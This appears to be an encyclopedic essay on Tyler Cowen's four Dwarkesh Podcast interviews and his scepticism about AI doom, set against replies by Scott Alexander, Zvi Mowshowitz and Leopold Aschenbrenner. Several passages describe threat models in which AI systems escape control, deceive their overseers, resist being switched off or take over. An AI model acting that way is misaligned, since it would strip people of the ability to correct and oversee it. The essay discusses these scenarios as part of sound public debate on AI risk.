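# Tyler Cowen on the Dwarkesh Podcast and his scepticism about AI risk

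## Cowen, Patel and their four interviews

Tyler Cowen is an American economist who has written a widely read blog since 2003. Dwarkesh Patel hosts a podcast of long interviews, many of them with people who build artificial intelligence. Cowen was Patel's guest four times between 2020 and 2025, and he set out a combination of views on AI that few other people hold. He thinks AI is a very important technology but will raise economic growth only slowly. He finds the case for an AI catastrophe weak, yet he thinks war may well end civilisation as we know it. Patel argued with him about much of this, as have several writers on AI safety.

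Four terms come up throughout. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilisation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. The AI doom argument is that AI more capable than people is likely to escape human control and kill or disempower humanity. The usual reasoning is that power would help a system with the wrong goals achieve almost any of them, and that the system would have reason to stop people from switching it off.

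Cowen is a professor at George Mason University in Virginia and directs the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute there. His doctoral adviser was Thomas Schelling, the theorist of nuclear deterrence. He runs the blog Marginal Revolution with his colleague Alex Tabarrok, and the two looked back on its first two decades in *Celebrating Marginal Revolution's 20th Anniversary* (2023), an episode of Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler. Two of his books shaped Patel's early questions. *The Complacent Class* (2017) predicted that America, having grown averse to change, would face a crisis it was too inflexible to handle. *Stubborn Attachments* argued for economic growth because its long-term returns are enormous.

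Patel was 19 and a student at the University of Texas at Austin when he started his podcast in 2020. He called it The Lunar Society, after a British dinner club that was part of an intellectual movement, the Midlands Enlightenment, according to Wikipedia's *Dwarkesh Patel*. Since being renamed the Dwarkesh Podcast, it has had Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever as guests. In May 2026, TRIGGERnometry's *Guest Spotlight* (2026) introduced him as "Silicon Valley's favourite podcaster" and the co-author, with Gavin Leech, of *The Scaling Era*, a book on AI.

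### The four interviews

The first interview appeared on 10 July 2020, according to the episode list of Patel's *Dwarkesh Podcast* (2020). The second followed in 2022, after Cowen published a book on finding talented people. The third, *Hayek, Keynes, & Smith on AI, animal spirits, anarchy, & growth* (2024), came out on 31 January 2024, and the fourth, *The #1 bottleneck to AI progress is humans* (2025), on 9 January 2025. There appears to have been no fifth interview by December 2026.

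| Published | Occasion and place | Length | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2020 | First summer of the pandemic; Patel a student in Austin | 47 min | The pandemic, growth, war, advice for young people |
| 2022 | Cowen's book *Talent* | 1 h 35 min | How to spot talent; existential risk and the long term |
| 31 January 2024 | Cowen's book *GOAT*, on the greatest economists; Washington | 1 h 42 min | Keynes, Hayek and Smith; cheap weapons; AI |
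| 9 January 2025 | On stage at the Progress Conference 2024, Berkeley | 59 min | AI and economic growth |

The last date can mislead, because Patel recorded the fourth interview before the American presidential election of November 2024. Cowen's remarks about AI in it therefore reflect the models of that autumn. The one that had impressed him was OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model.

### Caplan and Varanasi

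Patel reached Cowen through another George Mason economist, Bryan Caplan. A *New York Times* profile of Patel tells the story, and Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh!* quotes it at length and confirms the George Mason parts. Patel was taking online classes and was bored when he sent Caplan an unsolicited email describing how three of Caplan's books had changed his views on immigration, education and how many children to have. Caplan wrote back encouragingly, and after more correspondence Patel asked to interview him for a podcast. Caplan was struck that Patel had "his own close-reading questions" instead of the ten that everyone else asks.

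Caplan and his sons happened to spend a couple of months that summer in Austin, at the home of Steve Kuhn, a former hedge fund manager. Patel had lunch with Caplan nearly every day and came to Kuhn's house for pickleball, intellectual salons and role-playing games, including one Caplan had written. Kuhn offered to invest in the podcast for equity.

The first funding the profile records came from Anil Varanasi, co-founder of the network-infrastructure company Meter and a former student of Caplan's. Patel had a couple of blog posts and one episode at that point, the one with Caplan. Varanasi asked how much he would need to keep going for six months. Patel, a student living with his parents, answered that he would not need much, and Varanasi sent him $10,000. Varanasi has made similar offers to other promising young people.

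Caplan also helped Patel get other guests, including Cowen. Cowen had once picked out Caplan in much the same way. He told Patel in 2022 that he met Caplan at an event when Caplan was still in high school, that Caplan seemed to have sought him out, and that he immediately decided to keep track of Caplan.

In *My Dwarkesh Story*, Caplan is proud of his part but careful not to overstate it. He writes that Patel "probably would have done just as well without me", though "conceivably I really was the marginal factor".

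### Emergent Ventures and the 2022 grant

Cowen runs Emergent Ventures, a grant programme at the Mercatus Center. It launched with $1 million from the Thiel Foundation to back people with ambitious, untested ideas (Mercatus Center, 2018). Blake Masters, the foundation's president at the time, argued that academics avoid risk because they want their peers' esteem and venture capitalists avoid it because they want reliable profits, which leaves a gap for someone to fill. By May 2021 the programme had raised $60 million and funded more than 200 projects, according to George Mason University's *With Emergent Ventures, Tyler Cowen puts money where his mind is*. It had reached its 51st cohort by January 2026, and the winners listed in Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 51st cohort* (2026) include a philosopher with new arguments for the existence of God and someone studying how people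 use AI boyfriends and girlfriends.

In answers to a questionnaire for the American Economic Association, Cowen said that he chooses the winners himself. He sends many proposals to outside reviewers who know technical areas he may not know well. He deliberately does not advertise, but people, usually earlier winners, recommend projects to him almost every day. He gives rejected applicants no feedback.

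Patel's 2022 interview, *Talent, Collapse, & Pessimism of Sex*, goes further into how Cowen chooses grant recipients. Applicants first send in a piece of writing. Cowen gives it weight because he regards writing as a form of thinking, trusts himself as a reader, and wants to support public intellectuals, among others. A video call of about half an hour follows. He sometimes asks applicants directly why they want this grant from him, and turns down those without a credible answer even when the talent and the idea are good. He is a little suspicious of humble applicants, since he thinks that most people who will make something of themselves are arrogant, and that showing arrogance takes at least some courage. He finds few cases difficult because applicants seem to him to fall into two clear groups. If he agonises over one, he concludes that the answer should probably be no.

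Patel returned to the subject on stage two years later. Cowen agreed that three minutes of a call can tell him a great deal, and said that applicants often fail because of one question they cannot answer. Someone with an idea for a charity, for example, may never have thought about how to find donors. He guessed that a transcript alone would be worth about a quarter as much to him as the call, but said "We don't know" when asked what made up the other three quarters.

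This is candid, but it makes the method hard to assess from outside. Cowen calls talent-spotting an art. He believes foundations make too many large grants and too few small ones, but admits he could give Patel no data to support this. He also thinks the money matters little for many winners. His approval becomes a credential, which he considers mostly a good thing because it helps the people he picks.

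Patel received his own award in April 2022. Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 19th cohort* (2022) lists him as "Dwarkesh Patel, Austin, podcasting and general career support" and gives no sum. *Talent* came out the following month, so he was already a winner when he questioned Cowen about how winners are chosen. The same cohort includes Marius Hobbhahn, whose grant was for AI safety among other topics. Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, sixteenth cohort* (2021) lists Leech, Patel's later co-author, as a doctoral student in AI. Cowen's doubts about the AI doom argument evidently did not stop him from funding people who worked on the risk.

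Cowen has described an Emergent Ventures grant as "something you can win that's not about connections". Anyone can apply, and Patel may well have won his on merit alone, but he is not a clear example because Cowen had known him for nearly two years by then and had met him through a close colleague.

### Publicity and mentorship

People sometimes go further and describe Cowen as Patel's mentor. Cowen had talked about mentors in their first interview, *The Great Reset*, when Patel asked what advice he would give a 19-year-old. He recommended getting at least one really good mentor, preferably two or three, and finding a small group of friends you love talking to. He thought that mentors teach only a few things and that you should ignore most of what they say. He valued them for giving "a glimpse of what you can be", which he thought even very clever young people are oddly bad at seeing for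 themselves. His example was Walter Grinder, whom he met at about 14 and who tried to read as many books as possible. Cowen could not remember whether Grinder had ever told him to do the same, and did not think it mattered.

Patel then asked whether a listener could absorb that sort of ambition from podcasts without knowing the person. "Well, maybe you should tell me," said Cowen. He said it might work to some extent, but he still thought in-person mentors were very important and recommended having both.

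By that loose definition, Cowen may have been a mentor to Patel, but so may anyone else Patel watched closely. There is firmer evidence that Cowen publicised Patel's work. In *My new podcast with Dwarkesh Patel* (January 2024), Cowen called him "one of the very best interviewers around". The notes to *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), an episode of the podcast Uncapped, quote Cowen as calling him "highly rated but still underrated". Cowen also volunteered to say a few words for Jane Street, the trading firm that sponsored the fourth interview, and Patel noted that no previous guest had taken part in a sponsorship.

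Cowen gave Patel his warmest compliment during that interview, while they were arguing about whether young people are getting less competent, as Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, had suggested the day before. Cowen thought that the spread was widening. In his view, a thick band around the middle was doing worse, while the best were far more impressive than their predecessors, which was clear in chess, where performance is easy to measure. He asked Patel's age, and then whether earlier times had had a 24-year-old doing the equivalent of his podcast. He thought it obvious that "the young peaks are doing better. You're proof." Patel offered the young Winston Churchill as a counterexample, and Cowen called Churchill's early career mostly a failure. One podcaster is very weak evidence about a generation, but the remark shows how highly Cowen rated Patel.

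Patel has said less about how Cowen helped him. He comes closest about twenty minutes into their first interview, when they were discussing whether online teaching could replace a university. Patel, then a student, said he had learned from Cowen's books and videos and could now put questions to him as well: "I get the privilege of Tyler Cowen without going to George Mason." He was expressing gratitude for access, not crediting Cowen with guiding his career. Cowen may also have helped with introductions. He promised grantees access to his contacts among the technology elite, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tyler Cowen's Free Market Think Tank Takes Innovative Approach to Tech Grants*. Such contacts would have been very useful to an interviewer with Patel's interests, but crediting any particular guest to them would be a guess.

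Caplan and Varanasi deserve more credit than Cowen for the podcast's survival in its first months. Caplan gave Patel his first interview, kept him company for a summer and introduced him to Cowen. Varanasi paid for half a year of work when there was almost nothing to judge it by. Cowen was already well known when he helped early on by appearing as a guest, but his grant arrived when the podcast was nearly two years old. If Caplan is right that Patel would probably have succeeded without Caplan's help, it is even more likely that he would have succeeded without Cowen's.

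Patel also did not go easier on Cowen after receiving the grant. In 2020, when they had no financial ties, he asked how *Stubborn Attachments* could count on continuous growth when *The Complacent Class* took a cyclical view of history. By the fourth interview, Patel had received the grant and Cowen was helping out with the sponsor. Patel still opened by asking why AI would not bring growth of more than 20% a year, and then disputed one answer after another.

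## Why Cowen doubted the AI doom argument, 2020 to 2023

Cowen doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe, but he was pessimistic about humanity's long-term future. In 2020 he told Patel that he had once guessed, half joking and half serious, that humanity had 700 or 800 years left. When Patel asked what would end it, he named weapons of mass destruction. He said that a major war is unlikely in any one year but will happen given enough time. He thought such a war might end civilisation as we know it without necessarily killing everyone.

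### War and the ticking clock

Cowen gave no yearly probability, but the argument is easier to judge with one. If the chance of such a war is 0.1% in any year, the chance of avoiding one for 800 years is 0.999^800, or about 45%. The chance of at least one such war in that time is therefore about 55%, having passed 50% after 693 years.

The answer depends heavily on the yearly risk and on whether that risk holds steady. At 0.01% a year, the chance over 800 years is only about 8%. If the yearly risk started at 0.1% and halved every century, the total chance of war would never go much above 18%. Cowen therefore needs a reason to think the yearly risk will not fall, and his reason is that destructive weapons get cheaper. He asked Patel what happens when a nuclear weapon costs $50,000. He put a starker version to the podcaster Lex Fridman in the episode *Tyler Cowen: Economic Growth & the Fight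 Against Conformity & Mediocrity*, asking how many months would pass before somebody destroyed a city if anyone could do it for a million dollars, knowing they would be caught and sentenced to death.

Patel put the arguments of two optimists to Cowen. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence has declined over time. Cowen thought Pinker's data fitted equally well with major wars becoming rarer but each one being worse than the last. There have been too few major wars to tell which view is right. The physicist David Deutsch argues that free societies can stay ahead of their enemies because they innovate faster. Cowen replied that destroying things costs far less than building them. He also expected the trouble to come from a wacky general, an insane president or a false alarm rather than from a future Nazi power with better bombs.

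By 2022 Cowen was saying more about what would follow a nuclear war. When Patel objected that such a war could hardly kill everyone, Cowen agreed that it probably would not, but expected it to leave a tiny population with medieval living standards, feudal rule and a great deal of violence. Patel pointed out that people had emerged from feudalism once already. Cowen answered that humans had made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years, that nobody knows why, and that few of the many fairly separate societies that existed in 1500 got much further.

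The weakest step in the argument is the claim that survivors of a terrible war might never industrialise again, which is what makes the war an existential risk. Cowen first said that we would be set back "kind of forever", then retreated to saying that we don't know. One industrial revolution is too little evidence to judge how likely survivors would be to manage another, and they would start with books and ruins that nobody had in 1500.

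His short horizon also makes him less willing to give up growth for safety, because growth still matters a lot over a few centuries. Someone who expects humans to settle other galaxies can justify almost any sacrifice for a slightly better chance of survival, but Cowen thinks the distances in space are too great for that. In 2018 he told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, that his most likely forecast was about 10 billion people for some centuries, but not for 50,000 years (Wiblin 2018, *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*).

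### The sloppiest developer

Patel's questions about AI in 2022 arose from a discussion of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members put existential risk first because so many people could live in the future. Cowen agreed with them that existential risk matters much more than almost anyone thinks, but disagreed about what to do about it. Apart from asteroid defence, which he favours, he saw few good measures that differed much from familiar ones such as growing the economy and supporting science. He said that worrying about existential risk did not help anyone decide how tough to be over Ukraine.

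He treated AI in the same way. He argued that if AGI is dangerous, the outcome will depend on the worst safety procedures anywhere, as it does when laboratories handle dangerous pathogens, and that regulators can do little about those procedures. He did not object to technology companies training their staff in alignment, but he argued that "it's the sloppiest people you've got to worry about" and that they would not receive the training.

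Patel objected that the leading American companies, such as OpenAI, were perhaps the ones that cared more about alignment. Cowen said this would not matter, because more "screwed up successors" would arrive ten years later and bring the disaster. He was granting the AI doom argument for the sake of discussion and also said he did not believe it, so the ten years are not his forecast.

New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023) quotes a talk Cowen gave at the University of St Andrews in December 2022. He said that even if alignment succeeded in 97% of cases, which he thought nobody seriously expected, the other 3% of systems could still reproduce and take over. He also suspected that people who obsess over alignment had so far made AI riskier by getting everyone to think about the terrible things it could do.

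A ten-year delay would be worth something even on Cowen's own terms, because he expects civilisation to break down within centuries and still thinks it well worth making those centuries richer. Ten more years for eight billion people comes to 80 billion years of life, even if nobody uses the time to make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner debated Cowen at an Emergent Ventures conference and then wrote up his side in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*. He thought a six-month pause in 2023 would achieve little, because alignment research was going too badly to benefit from it. A pause might be worth much more later, once better research was under way.

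The comparison with pathogens also omits the defences that careful developers could build. If a careless developer arrived ten years late, the careful ones would have improved their systems for ten more years and might use them to detect and stop the newcomer. Likewise, the unsafe 3% take over only if the other 97% cannot prevent it. Cowen could repeat his answer to Deutsch, that destroying is easier than building. If that is true of AI, a single careless developer might be enough, but Cowen assumed it without arguing for it.

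Even if this argument is right, it shows only that alignment work at the best companies would not save us. It gives no reason to think the danger is small.

### Radical agnosticism

Cowen gave his reason in March 2023, in the Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He claims that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history". American hegemony kept them physically safe, and technology did not change radically. He thinks AI is about to bring radical technological change, and that events in Ukraine or Taiwan may end Americans' physical safety. He expects AI to do considerably more good than bad, though he also expects plenty of bad.

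Cowen's main analogy is the printing press. It made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and he suggests that it had a part in Europe's wars of religion. Nobody in Gutenberg's day really foresaw these effects, yet anyone replaying history would choose to have the press. He says much the same of fire, which a cautious early human could have opposed by arguing that everything would burn.

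Cowen concludes from these cases that the right response to predictions of AI doom is "radical agnosticism". He argues that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology, so every specific scenario is unlikely, and an AI catastrophe is one distant possibility among many. He therefore declines to argue with the pessimists on their own terms.

He also has a theory of why intelligent people come to expect doom. Destruction is easier than creation, and much easier to describe. A good future depends on many things fitting together in ways nobody can describe in advance, so the longer people reason from a blank slate, the more pessimistic they become. At some point, he writes, your inner Hayekian or Popperian has to pull you away. Friedrich Hayek argued that no single mind can gather the knowledge scattered through a society, and Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the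 course of history. Cowen may well be right about this bias, which is a reason to find frightening stories somewhat less convincing, but he doesn't establish how much less.

Cowen anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answered that we cannot stay on the ground, because the calm period is ending anyway, and that we should at least get something in return. He thought AI could bring immense benefits, including help with other existential risks, and might prolong American hegemony a little. If the United States waited, he argued, it would get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He saw no hope of an international agreement when governments could not even revive the World Trade Organization. At St Andrews he had said that he could see the case for stopping AI if someone had a magic wand. Since nobody does,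 he thought the choice was whether America or China would come first.

Cowen is kinder to alignment researchers in the essay than he was in his talk three months earlier. He supports constructive work on the problem, as he would for any technology, and says he has paid for some of it. The Free Press republished the essay almost unchanged in early May.

Agnosticism is an odd position for someone who forecasts that war will cause civilisation to collapse. Cowen could reasonably reply that his forecast rests on a long record of wars, not on any particular story about who attacks whom. But anyone who can make the case for AI risk in equally general terms could use the same defence.

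### The replies of 2023

Scott Alexander called Cowen's reasoning the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine.

Alexander looked for a better version of the argument and considered three. Cowen might mean that inventions have never wiped out humanity, so we would need strong evidence to expect it of AI. Alexander replied that if astronomers spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth, nobody would be reassured by the lack of any record of what such ships do. He also argued that one could choose a different record, since by his count more intelligent human species have replaced less intelligent ones about a dozen times, and the less intelligent species died out each time.

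Perhaps Cowen means that doom is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. But anyone can lengthen the list by inventing outcomes, and they need not be equally likely. Or he might think that an unproven danger can be treated as zero risk. Alexander compares this to doctors saying early in 2020 that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people.

Alexander estimated the chance of human extinction from AI at 33% and asked for Cowen's estimate, since "distant possibility" could mean almost anything. He is less convincing when he says that total uncertainty about a statement should mean a probability of 50%. A person with no idea about AI would then give 50% each to extinction, a golden age and nothing much changing, which adds up to 150%. Alexander had just criticised Cowen for dividing up the possibilities arbitrarily, and this rule has the same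 problem.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, answered the essay almost line by line. He agreed with Cowen about nearly every earlier technology and was happy to go ahead with systems like GPT-4. His main objection was that doom is not a specific scenario. If people build something smarter and faster than themselves that can copy itself and pursue goals, he expects it to take control of the future, and he thinks most futures outside human control are bad for humans. He thinks he can predict this without knowing how it will happen, just as Cowen can predict war without knowing who will fight. He also used the essay's example of fire against it, arguing that someone could have predicted that humans with fire would come to dominate the Earth at the expense of other animals, without foreseeing anything else about history.

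If Mowshowitz is right about most futures, agnosticism is a reason for alarm, which makes his reply more damaging than Alexander's. But his claim is far from certain, because developers train their systems on human writing and try to make them do what people want, rather than picking them at random from all possible minds. Alignment researchers disagree about how far this helps once a system is more capable than its makers.

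Cowen replied to Alexander, who wrote back and linked to both replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*. According to Aschenbrenner, Cowen complained that Alexander and Mowshowitz had not applied historical analysis or dealt with the argument about China. Alexander had ignored China, but the complaint is unfair to Mowshowitz, who discussed both. Mowshowitz allowed that humanity might face a 50% chance of dying if America builds AGI quickly and 75% if China does, though he did not endorse those numbers. He argued that going ahead might then be the right choice, but that nobody should pretend the 50% is close to zero.

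Aschenbrenner tried to argue from premises Cowen accepted. He agreed that America had to beat China, and he put little weight on any specific scenario. He drew his historical examples from the Cold War, when false alarms nearly set off nuclear launches. Cowen had cited a near miss of this kind to Fridman and said that we "got very lucky". Aschenbrenner expected AGI to be a more powerful weapon than the nuclear bomb, and its builders did not yet know how to control it reliably. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over 20 years. He also recalled that Cowen had dismissed forecasts of imminent AGI a year earlier, saying they made his head hurt, and had then been wrong about the pace of progress.

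### The demand for a model

In May 2023 Cowen discussed AI risk with Russ Roberts on Roberts's podcast, EconTalk. According to the episode description, which Cowen reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he demanded a more convincing case from people worried about AI. He also thought they were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state.

*Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an actual mathematical model*, a forum post with excerpts from the conversation, quotes Cowen as saying he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end. Covid and climate change both had models that researchers could test against data. After 20 years of serious discussion of AGI, he said, "there isn't a single model done".

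A reader who commented on the same post doubted that anyone could meet this standard. The reader argued that ten million years ago, nobody could have built a data-tested model to show that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. There was no trend to extrapolate, since the two did not share a continent. Another reader built a simple model in which alignment improves at first, then falls rapidly once AI becomes better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing it. He sent it to Cowen and reported that Cowen agreed it was cool but not actual evidence.

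Others took up the challenge in more detail. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2022 argument into a probabilistic model. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, calculates how much avoiding a given risk would be worth. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's national income per head. If the danger falls within two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works.

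These models help people state their assumptions, but they do not supply what Cowen asked for, because somebody still has to choose the probability of catastrophe and no data exist to test it. His own forecast of war is little better supported. There is a record of past wars to draw on, but he came up with the figure of 700 or 800 years off the top of his head.

### The argument that survives

Alexander is right that uncertainty alone cannot make a catastrophe unlikely. Cowen's case is stronger when it compares the risks of building AI with the risks of holding back. Holding back would not make the world safe, because war would still be a danger and rival governments may build the technology anyway. The case for American restraint therefore depends on how much risk it would remove.

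At the illustrative rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of a civilisation-wrecking war over 20 years is about 2%. Aschenbrenner, an optimist by the standards of this debate, estimates the risk from AI over the same period at 5%. On those figures, the danger of war alone is not a good enough reason to rush. Cowen would also have to show that American restraint would leave most of the AI risk in place, because China or a careless company would go ahead regardless. That may be true, but to show it he would need to estimate the probabilities, which he declined to do on the grounds of radical agnosticism.

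## The 2024 interview: AI in a world that no one controls

In January 2024 Cowen argued to Patel that many states compete for power and nobody stands above them. He thinks the world has been decentralised since long before there were humans. Intelligence brings advantages in such a world, he argued, so somebody will always pursue more of it. He said that people who fear AI picture a monster that keeps growing while the "little people" look on. He compared humanity's position to walking a tightrope when it is too late to turn back, and he did not believe that anyone could just "wake up in the morning and legislate safety".

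### Safety from hegemons

Cowen said the strategy that has worked best so far is for fairly benevolent nations to become hegemons, states strong enough to impose order on others. He therefore wanted the United States, Britain and some other countries to dominate AI, though he did not expect the strategy to work forever.

He acknowledged the main weakness, which is that the American government has a long history of killing and enslaving people, and controlling AI, even indirectly, might make it worse. Decent behaviour on average would not be enough, because the worst period might decide the final outcome. He would still choose America over China or Russia. Patel thought people working on alignment often overlook this problem and imagine handing AI to a government that does what they would want, much as Keynes assumed people like himself would always be in charge.

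Mowshowitz, who had answered Cowen's 2023 essay, also wrote a long commentary on this interview. He argued that American dominance would require somebody in particular, whether the government or a handful of companies, to hold that power. They would have to restrict who could download the most capable models and monitor large computing clusters. Yet Cowen had told Patel that AI agents would trade with one another, develop their own currencies and build a system of property rights, all without a central plan. Mowshowitz thought the two forecasts were compatible only if somebody controlled access to the agents.

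A more serious gap in Cowen's argument is that past hegemons kept order among people, using weapons that had no goals of their own. A lead over China protects against AI systems that escape their makers' control only if the leader uses it to slow down and make its systems safer. His argument is a good reason to care who builds the most capable AI, but it does little to show that the builder will stay in charge.

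Patel asked what would have to be different for Cowen to join those who think AI risk is the main issue of the age. Cowen said he already considered it one of the main issues. He said he might hold very different views if he thought that international cooperation was very possible or that no other country could make progress on AI, but both seemed unlikely to him.

The second condition is not met, because China has its own AI companies. The first is harder to judge. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s while aiming missiles at each other. This partly supports Cowen's argument, since the two strongest powers led the negotiations, but it also shows that rivals can agree on limits when both fear the same thing.

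Cowen complained that when Beijing announced that AI systems must be safe and must not criticise the Communist Party, some very clever people wrongly concluded that China would not compete. Mowshowitz took this as a reference to himself and replied that he had made a narrower point. Opponents of regulation were saying that any American rules would hand the race to China, and he had pointed out that China was drafting heavy rules of its own. That is a fair answer to the claim that America must avoid all regulation, but it does not show that China would accept a binding limit on its most capable systems.

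### Does more intelligence make the world safer?

Cowen had once argued, in response to Alex Epstein's book *Fossil Future*, that uncertainty also extends to outcomes much worse than anyone expects. Patel reminded him of this and asked whether the same applied to AI. Cowen agreed that uncertainty is always a reason for worry. But he said that the world faces many risks and that AI will help with the others. He would worry more about AI if it were the only risk. He thought that people who grew up in stable times do not feel the other dangers vividly, so they are terrified when "this one monster comes along".

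Patel returned to the point half an hour later, arguing that intelligence is what would make nuclear weapons as cheap as Cowen feared. Cowen said his worry was really about cheap energy, though he granted that AI could bring it sooner. He also pointed out that humans are doing better than the other great apes, despite the risks they have created, and called that "a gamble I would take."

Mowshowitz thought the apes were a poor example. Being the most intelligent ape has gone very well for humans, which is a reason to hesitate before building something more intelligent than humans.

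Cowen's view of war also makes this claim harder to defend. If destroying things is cheaper than building them, as he told Patel in 2020, giving everyone more intelligence may help attackers more than defenders. The extra intelligence would make the world safer only if defenders got most of it or got it first, so the claim depends on his argument about hegemons.

### Is the universe legible?

Cowen doubted that AI could keep getting more useful just by getting smarter. He had no technical reason to expect progress to stall, and said it would be weird if scaling, the practice of training larger models on more data, stopped working. But he thought parts of the world may not be "legible", meaning that more intelligence would not help anyone understand them. His example was uniting general relativity, the theory of gravity, with quantum mechanics, the theory of very small things. He said physicists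 may have already reached the frontier, with no final layer to find. He suggested that further gains might not be possible after about "GPT 5.5".

Patel answered that billions of AI copies could make progress even if discoveries kept getting harder, as long as the number of copies grew faster than the difficulty. Cowen thought the number would matter less than how good the best system was and how well it fitted into everything else.

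AI's results in mathematics in 2026 count against the view that AI progress will stall early. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

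A third result gives Cowen some support. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. Many researchers had hoped for n^2. AI found this limit and reached it, but no future system can beat it, however intelligent, so limits of the kind Cowen had in mind do exist.

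The evidence from physics is thinner. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got 49 right. Some of its answers looked wrong at first only because the human solutions contained errors. But the problems were well defined, and most would take an expert about a day or less. Cowen's own example, uniting relativity with quantum mechanics, remains open. It is much harder because nobody knows what the answer would look like, and the experiments that could test one may be out of reach.

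The physics example may not matter much for safety. Mowshowitz found it strange that Cowen judged intelligence by whether it could complete physics, when it has so many practical uses. A system does not need a theory of quantum gravity to break into computers or manipulate people. Computers are among the easiest things in the world to understand, because people designed them.

### Asking where a worry shows up in prices

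Late in the interview, Patel raised the political theorist Francis Fukuyama's worry about the "last man", the comfortable citizen of a liberal democracy who will no longer defend it. "It's a lot of words," said Cowen. He had once asked Fukuyama whether he had bet on the market falling, and Fukuyama had not. Cowen argued that even someone who makes no such bet should be able to say where the problem would show up in asset prices as it got worse. The same test applies just as easily to AI, though Cowen was not talking about AI here.

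Patel immediately asked where Cowen's $50,000 nuclear weapons showed up. Cowen said that the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing, would rise at some point, "probably not soon". Patel pointed out that the index was surprisingly low. Cowen had been talking about nuclear proliferation, but Mowshowitz took his answer as a forecast about AI and set up two prediction markets on it.

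This evidence supports Cowen's greatest fear no better than it supports Fukuyama's. He can say which price would move, but it has not moved, and he still believes in the danger. Someone worried about AI could give the same answer. Share prices are also a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because no investor would survive to profit from betting on it.

### What interest rates can reveal

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed a better version of the test. Cowen had promoted their original essay in the Marginal Revolution post *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023), where he called all three "favorite thinkers of mine".

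They look at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect AI to make them much richer have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect AI to kill them. If people save less, borrowers must offer more interest to attract the savings that remain. Both the best and the worst outcomes therefore push rates up, whereas they may push share prices in opposite directions. The simplest version of the argument is a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

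r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ is the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and consumption grows by 1% a year, the real rate is 2%. If growth rises to 30%, the real rate rises to 31%. A yearly risk of extinction works like a higher ρ, and a small risk raises the real rate by roughly the size of the risk.

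Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues wrote the original essay, so they concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly wrong. By transformative AI, they meant AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

The formula is much better at detecting explosive growth than moderate danger. Aschenbrenner's 5% chance of catastrophe over 20 years comes to about 0.26% a year, which would raise real rates by only a quarter of a percentage point even if the catastrophe meant extinction. Ordinary economic news can easily hide a change that small. Alexander's 33% would add about two points if the whole risk fell within 20 years, which would be hard to miss. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors do not share Alexander's fears, but they are almost no help in judging whether investors share Aschenbrenner's.

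Cowen's own catastrophe scenario fits the formula badly because it is a war that would leave survivors. People who expect hard times have a reason to save for them, which would lower interest rates, provided that borrowers still repaid their bonds afterwards.

Chow and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Uncertainty about growth makes people save as a precaution, which in a standard version of the model lowers the interest rate by ½θ² times the variance of growth. People may also still value extra money when they are rich, and so keep saving, if AI keeps producing new goods they badly want or if they care mainly about how much they have compared with others. In those two cases fast growth might not raise rates, though a risk of extinction still would.

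The economist Caleb Maresca's models differ on whether AI would raise or lower interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), he assumes that richer households will control more of the AI labour, and finds that competition for wealth before transformative AI arrives raises interest rates substantially. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a later paper of his, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero.

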